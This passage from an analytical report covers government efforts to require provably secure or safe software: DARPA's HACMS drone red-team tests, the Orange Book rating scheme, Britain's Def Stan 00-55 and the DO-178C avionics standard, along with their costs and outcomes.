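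Published accounts of the in-flight attacks disagree. Fisher and colleagues describe a second-phase attack in which the red team targeted the quadcopter from inside the Linux partition. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes an attack on the helicopter in February 2017, near Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona. The helicopter had one safety pilot aboard, who never touched the controls. DARPA's case study also describes an attack on the helicopter, but with two test pilots. A DARPA briefing paper, *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, repeats the case study's account and dates the program's demonstration to 2016.

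The first two accounts probably describe separate events. Trustworthy Systems lists an August 2015 demonstration in which the quadcopter carried a copy of Linux for the red team to attack. McKenna wrote in August 2017 that the helicopter demonstration had taken place earlier that year. Cofer and colleagues report attacks on both aircraft in flight.

The account with one pilot is more likely to be right, because it comes from people who worked on the helicopter's software and published it less than two years after the flight. But the helicopter has room for two pilots and flew several sorties, so a second person may have been aboard for some of them. DARPA may also have combined two flights into one. In its version, the pilots under attack remarked that the new software made no difference to the flying. Fisher and colleagues attribute a very similar remark to the safety pilot on a test flight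 in the second phase, and they don't mention an attack during that flight. The 2016 date matches neither flight and may just be imprecise.

DARPA cites its willingness to risk both pilots' lives as evidence of its confidence in the software, but the number of pilots has no bearing on how secure the software was. The risk was probably smaller than that suggests, because the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and take over if an attack succeeded. The six-week test with root access deserves more weight than the flight because it gave the attackers far more time.

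### What the tests leave open

HACMS had no matched control, such as a second team with the same money and time hardening the same vehicles by conventional means. The Air Team changed the quadcopter's processor, operating system, programming language, authentication and architecture, and the red team tested the result as a whole. The original quadcopter didn't encrypt its communications, so competent engineers could have stopped some of the baseline attacks without formal verification.

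In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, Cofer and colleagues flew an unsecured and a secured version of the quadcopter under the same attacks. McKenna describes what appears to be the same demonstration, and in his account even the unsecured version had an encrypted control link. The attackers entered through the camera's unprotected Wi-Fi, used a memory bug to reach the encryption keys, overwrote them with their own and replaced the ground station. On the secured version, they could still get into the camera but could not reach the keys.

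Partitioning stopped an attack that encryption alone did not, but this doesn't show that the partitions needed a proof. A well-tested but unverified kernel might also have held for six weeks, and no one made that comparison. The stronger reason to want a proof is that it also covers attacks the red team never thought of, as long as its assumptions hold.

The chain of proof also had gaps. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says the step from the theorems about the kernel to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal. The helicopter's networking component was ordinary C code, and the team relied on encryption to limit what an attacker could do with it. Most of the tool that assembled the final software had no proof either, according to a paper by Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins. Cofer therefore overstated the result when he said at a 2017 briefing, which McKenna covered,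 that his team had proofs that its systems contained no exploitable vulnerabilities.

Jamming was outside the program's scope, because no software can stop an attacker from flooding a radio channel. The team instead required the aircraft to follow a preset behavior when it lost contact, and added a module to the quadcopter that detects a flood of messages. Excluding jamming was reasonable for a research project, but it's a large exclusion for a military drone, since jamming is a standard way to attack one.

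Excluding harmful but valid commands was a choice about the specification. Cofer and colleagues treated every command from an authorized user as legitimate, including one to crash the aircraft, because they thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a military operator may do. As a result, an attacker who takes over the ground station can destroy the aircraft without violating any property the team proved.

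*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor et al., 2025) collects examples of unsafe commands that two widely used autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, accept. ArduPilot lets an operator open a drone's parachute while the drone is still climbing, although its documentation says not to. PX4 limits a drone's pitch rate to 220 degrees per second by default but accepts settings up to 1,800. When two related settings are high, a limit of 221 is enough to cause a crash. Every command is well-formed and within its permitted range, so a check for authentication and format would not block it.

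Amorim and colleagues argue that the HACMS quadcopter's design would be open to attacks of this kind, though neither example comes from that aircraft. They propose adding a run-time monitor that checks each command against rules about order, values and circumstances, and using seL4 to keep attackers from bypassing it. The HACMS geofence works on the same principle, but it restricts only where the aircraft goes. Someone still has to write the monitor's rules, which is a lot of work for a protocol with more than 300 commands.

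### What it cost

The Air Team's project, SMACCM, had a budget of $18 million over four and a half years, or $4 million a year. HACMS as a whole cost more, since this figure leaves out the Ground Team. For comparison, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) puts the agency's applied research in information and communications technology at $371 million for fiscal year 2014. SMACCM's annual budget was about 1% of that.

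If the team spent the money evenly, the first phase cost about $6 million, or $75 for each of the quadcopter's 80,000 high-assurance lines of code. This figure is very rough, and it includes developing the languages and tools as well as early work on the helicopter. It is still well below the $250 to $510 a line estimated above for seL4, mainly because the team proved much less about each line. A government that wanted to repeat HACMS in a field with nothing like seL4 to start from should expect to pay more.

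### The procurement cycle that the organizers hoped for

DARPA pays for research and demonstrations, but other parts of the military buy most of the equipment. Fisher and colleagues hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which military tenders that require proofs would lead to safer civilian products. That cycle could not begin until the military's buyers acted on the results.

HACMS gave this plan a decent start. Boeing's defense engineers, as well as its researchers, had applied the methods to a real helicopter. The Air Team released its models, software and tools as open source, so new bidders could build on them. During the third phase, researchers also studied how to use the technology in ground robots, satellites, networked weapons and ship control systems. Each study produced a report on which HACMS tools would help, and some included a small working example.

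There was also an early sign of civilian reuse. *Security Hardened Cyber Components for Nuclear Power Plants* (Franusich, 2016) describes a prototype toolkit that the company SpiralGen built with HACMS technology to secure nuclear power plants. But a US Department of Energy grant funded the work, so it isn't much evidence that suppliers would carry the skill into civilian markets on their own.

The cost of verification determines how much the cycle depends on tenders. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that developers can now build high-assurance systems on seL4 for less than the cost of traditional testing. If this holds generally, companies that know how to use the methods have a good reason to adopt them even when no buyer requires it. But if Fisher and colleagues are right about the added effort and delay, a supplier that verifies its software will often lose to one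 that doesn't, unless the military buyer requires proof in the tender and rejects cheaper bids without it.

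## The Orange Book: security ratings for commercial computers

The Pentagon tried to create a market for provably secure computers about thirty years before HACMS. In 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book after its cover. The Pentagon expected demand for high ratings, first from the military and then from business, to repay vendors for seeking them. The scheme produced 76 ratings between 1984 and 1998. Only 15 were in the top three classes, which the scheme's designers cared about most, and only four of those were in the top class, which required proof.

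### From building secure systems to rating them

The military used to run classified jobs in batches on computers in locked vaults. Time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once, made that impractical. By 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, whose work was mostly unclassified, wanted to plan its occasional secret missions on a mainframe that people without clearances also used. A Pentagon task force had just concluded that no existing system could do this safely. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of such systems cost the service $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million research program.

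The panel assumed that the government would finish the research and issue a specification, and suppliers would then build to it. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, finds it surprising that the panel's report didn't discuss the commercial computer industry, for which the government was only one customer among many. The program's main project, a version of the Multics operating system rebuilt around a security kernel, collapsed in 1976. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the service never fully funded the work. DARPA supported at least four other secure systems, but government contractors were building them, and nobody had worked out how to get the results into commercial products.

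In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, who had moved from running DARPA's computer security research to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the strategy. Vendors would build secure products for all their customers, and the government would evaluate them. Lipner could not establish exactly what prompted the change, but it had obvious attractions. Schaefer, the evaluation center's former chief scientist, recalls in the memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the military's custom systems became harder to maintain as manufacturers discontinued the hardware and developers moved on. Vendors also found evaluation less objectionable than building to a government specification.

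Walker wanted the evaluators to work openly with industry and proposed housing them in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President. The center opened inside the NSA in 1981. That may have reduced civilian interest. Vendors said that the Orange Book's military associations limited its appeal outside government contracting, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, written in about 1990.

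### What the ratings required

Each class included the requirements of the classes below it. The counts in the table are Lipner's and include repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product.

| Class | What it added | Ratings, 1984–1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Nothing; the product had failed to reach a higher class | not counted |
| C1 | Logins, and users' control over who may open their files | 1 |
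| C2 | Records of each user's actions, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, with rules that users cannot waive | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, and a search for hidden ways to leak data | 6 |
| B3 | Strict separation of the security code from all other code, and a convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, and proof that it fits the model | 4 |

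Roger Schell, the center's deputy director and the originator of the security kernel, insisted on a small set of fixed, ranked classes. A rival proposal would have let developers choose their own combination of requirements. Schell argued that procurement officers were experts in buying, not in comparing technical designs, and needed to be able to look up the right class and pick a product from a list.

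A drawback of fixed classes was that a product with simple functions and very strong evidence behind them could not get a high rating, because A1 required all the features of B3. Candidates for A1 were therefore large. Honeywell's SCOMP had about 20,000 lines of security-critical code and DEC's VAX kernel nearly 50,000 statements, compared with 8,700 lines for seL4. Observers outside the United States thought the candidates' size was partly why the proofs were so hard.

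The rules that users could not waive came from a model by David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation. A user cleared for Secret may read files marked Secret or lower, but not Top Secret ones. Under a second rule, a program may have read access to file a and write access to file b only if b's classification is at least as high as a's. The military trusts a cleared officer not to copy secrets into an unclassified file, but a program the officer runs might contain hidden code that copies them. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system remains secure if it starts in a secure state and its every step obeys the rules.

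In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that responds to any request by lowering every user, program and file to the lowest classification, so anyone can then read everything. McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem still held for this system. Specialists disagree about whether that refutes the Bell-LaPadula model.

### Why A1 did not require proof of the code

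To earn an A1 rating, a vendor had to specify the system's design formally and use approved software tools to show that the specification satisfied the security model. The vendor did not have to prove that the code matched the specification, and usually compared the two by hand. An A1 rating therefore did not require most of what NICTA later proved about seL4.

The authors had originally wanted higher levels as well. A 1979 proposal included one level for proofs about source code and another for analysis of the compiled program. A class for verified code, called A2, stayed in the drafts until January 1983. Schaefer says they removed it because it made no sense to define a class that nobody could reach and that they would have to rewrite if the technology improved. Users of the Gypsy verification system managed a few lines a day, and at that rate, proving the code of DEC's kernel would have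 taken very roughly 40 to 110 person-years. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills.

Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof" because proving a design correct proves nothing about the program that actually runs. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought design proofs were sensible. He argued that code proofs were useless if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, the vendor would be three or four versions further on.

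Neumann was probably right about what was worth attempting in the 1980s. But Boyer and Moore had also warned about projects in which one team wrote the code and another wrote the specifications. This happened on one early project at the System Development Corporation, where the programmers finished first and the proof team ended up deriving its specification from the code. The company learned from this. On Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, its proof specialists reviewed the programmers' designs and code and found problems early.

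### RACF's evaluation

IBM's RACF was an add-on that gave the company's mainframes the logins, file permissions and audit records that their operating system lacked. A 1982 draft of the criteria named it as an example of a C2 product, so IBM had good reason to expect that rating. All such examples were later removed from the text.

The center did not charge for evaluations. A team from the government and its research contractors studied the product and its documentation, decided whether it met each requirement of the class, and published a report. RACF's evaluation ended in 1984 with a C1, a rating no other product ever received. According to Lipner, people at the time attributed the rating to RACF's failure to clear old data from storage before reusing it. IBM's engineers thought clearing the data would slow the system too much. Schaefer, who presented the certificate, instead blames IBM's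 decision to let customers turn off auditing to improve performance. Both explanations could be true, and in each, IBM put its customers' demand for speed ahead of a security requirement. A competing product, ACF2, did clear old data and earned a C2 at about the same time.

RACF's shortcomings were clear from the Orange Book's text, but later vendors had to argue about what the text meant. C2 required controls over "named objects", and evaluators and vendors disagreed about whether channels between running programs counted. In 1988 an entry in an online forum for such disputes defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security." The forum accumulated more than 2,500 entries.

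The evaluators treated each ruling as precedent. Schaefer writes that a ruling could take weeks, months or even years and always seemed to add requirements, which people at the center called "criteria creep". While waiting for a ruling, the vendor had to guess, and a wrong guess about the architecture was very expensive to correct.

### Two attempts to sell A1

In 1985, Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, or SCOMP, became the first product to reach A1. It began as the part of the Air Force's Multics project that would connect terminals to the mainframe. The approved proof tools were slow and could not process the whole specification, so the team did a lot of tedious analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the machines and never broke even.

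When Honeywell moved SCOMP to newer hardware, it asked its marketing staff how much larger the market would be for an A1 system than for a B3 one. They estimated 5% at best. The main difference between the two classes was the proof, so the figure is a fairly direct estimate of how many extra customers a proof would attract. If the new version had sold as badly as the old one, 5% would have meant one or two more machines. Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3. BAE Systems was still selling a descendant of the product in 2014.

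Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) conceived a security kernel for its popular VAX computers in 1981. It had a research prototype running by 1984 but did not start full field tests with outside users until late 1989. During development, the team kept its main machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network. The field test went very well, and the developers were confident of an A1 rating, although they never finished the formal specification.

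DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990. The VAX model it ran on was by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Most seriously, the kernel was for shared computers, and customers were moving to individual workstations. DEC had plans to fix these problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost. Some of the people involved thought there were enough buyers. The manager responsible, Steven Lipner, who later wrote the history of the Orange Book, disagreed and decided that cancelling was better than "living with an unprofitable offering".

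Neither company published a full account of its costs, but there are good figures for LOCK, a secure system that the NSA funded. *TCSEC* (Smith 2013), a talk by one of LOCK's engineers, puts the work on the system's security-critical core at 211,000 hours, or about 120 person-years, including design, documentation and testing as well as proof. The team completed its proofs and shipped a LOCK-based mail filter for classified networks. A 90-day study of that product found that ordinary testing uncovered far more flaws than the formal work did. This was to be expected because the formal work covered only a few security properties, but it would have made the expense harder to justify to a customer.

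### The vicious circle

Evaluation delayed products, which hurt their sales. A vendor typically took three to six years to develop and release a product, and the center often began its evaluation late in that period. By 1990 it was completing only about five evaluations a year. Blacker's evaluation took five years. Many of the evaluators were recent graduates with little experience of complex systems. One of the center's staff told the National Academies committee, "We don't speed things up." By the time a product received its rating, the vendor was often already selling a newer one.

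Government buyers then had to choose between an outdated, expensive system with a high rating and a modern, cheaper one without one. They usually chose the modern system and relaxed their requirements. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a participant who saw requests for bids with strong security requirements that the buyers later "waived, watered down". Because sales were low, vendors had to spread the cost of the proofs and the evaluation over a few machines, which raised prices and gave later buyers even more reason to choose other systems.

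Some requirements failed because too few suppliers could meet them. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no product met it. When Multics became the first system with a B2 rating, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for B2 because only one supplier could bid. Vendors therefore could not count on a requirement until several of them had met it, and few wanted to go first. Other buyers asked for far more than they needed. Schaefer remembers requests for A1 products where B1 would have been enough, and at least one request for A2, a class that did not exist.

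Export controls shrank the market further. Products that reached B3 or A1, or could have, needed government approval for each foreign customer and each use. The rationale was that secure computers in the wrong hands would hamper American intelligence gathering. The Pentagon was therefore asking vendors to reach the top classes while another part of the government restricted foreign sales of products that did. The National Academies found only about 15 license applications a year and reported that the government had granted every one over the previous three years. But these figures leave out products that vendors never built, so they don't show that the controls were harmless. Large computer companies earned half or more of their revenue abroad, and the committee thought none of them would put a mainstream product through the approval process.

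The civilian market that might have made up for all this never appeared. Banks cared more about unauthorized changes to data than about disclosure, and companies had no clearances for the labels to match. Their security staff mostly dealt with people who misused legitimate access, such as an employee who lowered customers' bills for a fee, and secrecy labels don't stop that kind of misuse.

Even the military found the rules awkward. A shared printer, for example, has to handle documents at every level, so its software must read Top Secret data and write to an unclassified queue. Designers had to exempt such programs from the rule on writing and then find another reason to trust them. Lipner cites a Navy email experiment in which a system built on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable.

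### "C2 by '92"

In July 1987 a government committee on information security ordered federal agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive data. The center promoted this under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors completed 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998, with a peak of 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline. Repeat evaluations make the rise look larger than it was, but by then most major vendors were having their operating systems rated.

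The rule worked because C2 was not very demanding. It required logins, permissions and audit records, which ordinary customers could also use, and no formal proof. Vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated and sold the same product to everyone, so they could spread the cost over all their sales. Agencies hardly had to enforce the rule because, according to Lipner, it became difficult to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation.

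The gain in security is less clear. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway. Much of the documentation evaluators demanded was of no use to the developers, and some vendors hired contractors just to write it. A rating could also be limited to a setup few people would choose. In 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled.

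### The Common Criteria

Only American vendors could use the Orange Book scheme, so other countries set up their own, and companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. The new scheme followed the European practice of rating assurance separately from functions, so a simple product could earn a high assurance level. Schaefer thinks this went too far, because buyers now face a huge number of slightly different requirements that even experts find hard to compare.

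The Common Criteria attracted far more products, and evaluators completed 200 to 300 evaluations a year in the late 2000s and early 2010s. But few were at the high levels. Smith found that a large share stopped at the fourth of seven assurance levels, a level that some specialists consider barely tolerable. According to a 2006 government report that he cites, an evaluation at that level cost $150,000 to $350,000 and took 9 to 25 months. He also estimated that only 3% to 6% of the security products reviewed in trade magazines in 2003 and 2004 had been through an evaluation.

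Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better than others once independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It replaced them with narrow tests of particular features.

### Market size and enforcement

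Lipner concludes that government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products, and that neither government nor commercial customers valued the changes the Orange Book required. He knew the scheme well, having served on the Air Force's 1972 panel and reviewed the criteria before publication. But he has a stake in this explanation, because he gave it as his reason for cancelling DEC's kernel.

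Another explanation, for which there is good evidence, is that the government did not enforce its own requirements. The National Academies committee looked at 30 government requests for bids from 1989. Five had no security requirements, and of the ten from the Defense Department, only two named an Orange Book class. The committee concluded that vendors had little reason to seek ratings when doing without them did not noticeably hurt sales. The Air Force even chose an unrated database for a new version of the Military Airlift Command's system for managing flights, about a year before evaluators could give any opinion on the database. That command's needs had helped start the research in 1970.

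The NSA did much the same. It deployed the mail filter built on LOCK without a completed A1 evaluation, partly because it wasn't prepared to pay for one. Schaefer could not persuade the evaluation center's director or most of its office chiefs to use any commercial product from the center's own list.

Smith reports that Schell still defended A1 on a panel in 2013, saying that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch and giving Blacker and Multics as examples. Smith had used Multics systems that did receive fixes, and he considered the claim unproven. When Smith showed him the figures for LOCK, Schell replied that its developers could not have followed the A1 process correctly, but he had no documents to support this. If Schell is right about the quality of A1 systems, the military passed up something valuable, but too little evidence survives to tell whether he is.

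The two explanations overlap, because weak enforcement reduced the number of buyers who insisted on a rating, and so was part of the reason Lipner's market was so small. But strict enforcement alone would not have been enough. With only one or two suppliers in the top classes, the military would have had to buy old hardware at monopoly prices until other vendors caught up. Strict enforcement would therefore have required faster evaluations and probably direct payments to the first few vendors. Banks would still not have wanted secrecy labels, and the military would have had to pay nearly all of the extra cost.

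## Safety standards for defense and avionics software

Vendors could sell computers without an Orange Book rating, but a supplier cannot opt out of a safety standard written into its contract. Britain's Ministry of Defence required formal methods for safety-critical software in its equipment for fourteen years from April 1991. Civil aviation regulators instead set objectives that manufacturers had to meet before they would approve an aircraft, and left most of the choice of methods to the manufacturers. This approach has lasted longer, and the British ministry eventually recommended it to its own suppliers.

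### Britain's requirement for formal methods

A minister told Parliament in April 1989 that the ministry wrote its own standard because it could find no adequate one for safety-related software in defense equipment (Hansard, 1989). He would not yet say how far the standard would make formal methods compulsory, but the draft of May 1989 required suppliers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally. It listed eight approved methods, including Z, a specification language based on set theory, according to *Formal Methods in the Development of Safety Critical Software Systems* (Williams, 1992).

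*The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022) reports that several defense companies tried to get the draft withdrawn. In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, Amey (2004) remembers a launch event where industry representatives queued up to explain that the standard couldn't work, but offered no other way to improve software. Amey wasn't neutral, since he worked for Praxis, which sold the skills the standard called for. Studies funded by the ministry itself also gave the objectors some support, finding that proofs were expensive and perhaps not mature enough for large systems.

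The ministry dropped the list of approved methods but kept the rest, and issued the result as Interim Defence Standard 00-55. A supplier had to write the specification in both English and mathematics, and check one against the other, for instance with a prototype. It then had to show that the design met the specification and that the code met the design. For each step it could use either a formal proof or a "rigorous argument", which gives the main steps of a proof without the detailed manipulation of symbols. The standard also required an approved compiler, independent verification and an independent safety assessment. A companion standard, 00-56, graded software from level 1 to level 4 by how much safety depended on it.

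### SHOLIS, the first full test

SHOLIS is a shipboard system that shows a Royal Navy crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land in the current conditions. A missing alarm could lead to the loss of an aircraft, and a false one could keep a helicopter from landing when it needs to. The ministry made 00-55 mandatory for the project, and Praxis wrote the software. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues say they believe SHOLIS was the first project completed under the 1991 standard.

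The software had about 27,000 lines of declarations and statements in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that leaves out features such as pointers and recursion because they make analysis difficult. Engineers wrote about 150 proofs for the Z specification, largely by hand. SPARK's tools generated about 9,000 claims about the code and proved 6,800 automatically. Nearly two-thirds of the claims were that the program would never divide by zero, overflow or make a similar run-time error.

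The team recorded 330 faults and the stage at which it found each. *Fault Breakdown*, a summary of these records, gives the shares in the table. The last column is calculated from the project's total of 19 person-years, assuming 220 working days a year.

| Activity | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Person-days per fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 2 |
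| Unit testing | 15.75% | 25% | 20 |
| Proof about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 11 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 6 |

Proof about the specification was therefore about ten times as efficient as unit testing, which runs each small piece of code separately. Some of that advantage came from going first, when there were more faults left to find. A fairer comparison is with a separate team that wrote test cases from the same specification, with similar effort, while two engineers worked on the proofs. The proof work found 50 faults in the specification, and the test writers found four. King and colleagues think this was because doing a proof requires people to understand exactly what the specification means. Sometimes the engineers noticed that the specification described the wrong behavior even though the proof would have succeeded.

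Nobody compared how serious the faults were. Most of those that the code proofs found were run-time errors that would have occurred only in very unlikely circumstances. But in one serious case, a sequence of button presses put the system into a state that the safety rules prohibited. Testing found errors in two critical calculations that the proof tools couldn't handle, because the tools did not model rounding precisely. Acceptance testing also found a few problems with requirements that the specification didn't cover, such as keeping the system working while someone replaced a circuit board. By 2004, Amey writes, sea trials and early use had revealed no errors.

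At $200,000 per person-year, the rate used above for seL4, SHOLIS cost about $140 a line, including management and testing, compared with $510 for seL4. Its guarantee was weaker than seL4's because only the most critical code was proved correct and the proofs about the specification were not checked by machine. Proof took only 7% of the effort. The companies that called 00-55 unworkable were wrong about software of this size, at least when a specialist firm wrote it. King and colleagues doubt that they could have done as much on a heavily distributed system.

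The customer did not review any of the proofs, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy the policy. An independent team inside Praxis checked a sample, and the other safeguard was the firm's own competence. A less careful supplier might have delivered 500 pages of bad proofs without anyone noticing.

### The C-130J and the cost of starting late

Lockheed's C-130J transport aircraft had to meet the strictest level of DO-178B, the civil standard at the time. The Royal Air Force, the lead military customer, also required static analysis of the software. About 80% of the core software in the aircraft's mission computer was written in SPARK. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* describes an error that engineers failed to find in about 30 person-days on a test rig, then located in about an hour with SPARK's analyzer.

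Lockheed reported saving 80% of its budget for the most demanding type of test coverage. The code reached those tests with less than a tenth of the faults usual in safety-critical software. Amey says that development cost a quarter of what Lockheed had expected, mainly because engineers rarely had to fix bugs and repeat tests. Amey and Chapman both worked for Praxis, which sold SPARK, and Chapman also credits Lockheed's mature processes and its precise tables of requirements. Lockheed got these savings from a low-effort check on how data moves through a program, and the correctness proofs came later, in Britain.

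Verification went much worse when it started late. Chapman describes an unnamed control system whose developers planned to convert their code to SPARK after testing it. Their code generator had produced a structure that SPARK handled badly, so progress slowed and the system missed its requirements. For the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the regulator demanded formal verification of about 100,000 lines of protection software that an American company had written without a formal specification. Jones and Thomas report that the work took four years, cost £7 million, and required a team that grew to more than 80 people. The state can therefore save a lot of money by announcing a verification requirement before suppliers start to design.

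### From required methods to safety cases

In 1997 the ministry replaced the interim 00-55 with a full standard and extended it from safety-critical software to all safety-related software. The full standard kept the requirement for formal methods and added examples from SHOLIS. But in January 2005 the ministry released a new version of 00-56 that required results instead of methods, and on 29 April it declared 00-55 obsolete.

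Suppliers now had to write a safety case. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues) quotes the definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) explains that this gave suppliers more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf components. A supplier can't easily produce a formal specification and proofs for an operating system that another company wrote ten years earlier, but it may be able to argue from test results, service history and isolation that the operating system can't cause an accident.

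The new approach was harder for the buyer. An official can check whether a supplier has delivered a formal specification, but judging whether an argument is convincing takes much more expertise. Menon and colleagues report that project teams felt the lack of guidance, for instance when judging the engine and cockpit software of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter. That project also shows how much depends on the contract. Britain bought eight of these helicopters from Boeing for about £259 million, then couldn't clear them for normal use and kept them in storage for years. The National Audit Office found in 2008 that the ministry had failed to secure in the contract the software access it needed for its safety checks.

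The ministry commissioned guidance on safety cases, but Jolliffe (2014) writes in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that several attempts fell short. People kept downloading the obsolete 00-55, which remained among the most popular defense standards. The ministry decided to reissue it for clarity and consistency. The reissued standard recommends civil standards such as DO-178, so Britain's requirement for formal methods did not return.

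The requirement to use formal methods didn't spread to civilian industry either. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends formal methods for its highest level but doesn't require them. According to Jones and Thomas, major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to change this.

### How DO-178C works

DO-178C is the current version of the civil avionics software standard, published in 2011 by industry committees in the United States and Europe. Regulators accept it as a way to show that software is fit for flight, and nearly every manufacturer uses it. The manufacturer first works out the worst that could happen if the software failed, which determines the software's level.

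| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Code that tests must exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

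A typical objective is that every piece of source code traces back to a requirement. Independence means someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, must do the checking. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, and most of its extra rigor comes from independence and a stricter rule on test coverage.

That rule is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Ground spoilers, for example, are wing panels that help an aircraft brake after landing but would be dangerous if raised in flight. In a simplified version of the logic on early Airbus A320s, they rise if both main landing gear legs are compressed or if the wheels are spinning fast.

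| Test | Left leg compressed | Right leg compressed | Wheels spinning | Spoilers rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left leg, tests 1 and 3 only in the right leg, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels. The outcome changes within each pair, so four tests are enough, out of eight possible combinations. A decision with 20 conditions has about a million combinations but may need only 21 tests.

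Engineers have to write these tests from the requirements, and only then measure which code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. MC/DC therefore checks how thorough the tests are, but it can't show that a requirement is wrong.

### Why regulators rely on process

For large aircraft, regulators want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that rate by testing the software would take impractically long.

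Suppose software has a probability p of failing in any hour, and that the hours are independent. The probability of no failures in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. To bring the bound down to one in a billion, a manufacturer needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand test rigs running day and night would need 340 years, and any significant change to the software would mean starting the test again.

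Even that assumes that the tests resemble real flights. Williams cites the computer scientist David Parnas's warning that such an estimate is only as good as its assumptions about how people will use the system, and dangerous failures often come from events that nobody expected. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice without a command, injuring more than 100 people. One of its sensor units had sent bursts of false data with a timing that the flight control software couldn't handle. Australian investigators knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model.

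For these reasons, regulators don't require a measured failure rate for software. Barroca and McDermid write in *Formal Methods* that it is generally accepted to be impractical to assess reliability at the level safety-critical systems need. DO-178C instead requires a careful development process, with stricter requirements at higher assurance levels. This approach is weak because, as *The Use of Formal Methods* points out, nobody has reliably shown that particular development methods produce better software.

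### Military use of civil certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't certify purely military aircraft, so each armed service decides whether its own aircraft are fit to fly. The Pentagon's handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, covers areas from structures to software but is only guidance. Each program selects and adapts the criteria that suit its aircraft, and the supplier must meet those written into the contract. A program can accept DO-178C evidence for its software, which is convenient for tankers and patrol aircraft based on airliners that already have civil certification.

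If software on a military aircraft falls short of a safety criterion, an official can formally accept the risk and let the aircraft fly, sometimes with restrictions. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, more serious risks need the approval of more senior officials. This flexibility is reasonable for a drone over an empty test range, or for an urgently needed aircraft in wartime. It also gives late suppliers some hope of a waiver, as computer vendors had when buyers relaxed their Orange Book requirements. An airline has no comparable official who can waive the rules because it needs the aircraft.

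DASA, Australia's military aviation safety authority, refers programs to the Pentagon's software safety handbook and to an engineering society's standard for safety plans. For the C-130J, Britain's RAF asked for more than the civil standard required.

### Letting proof replace tests

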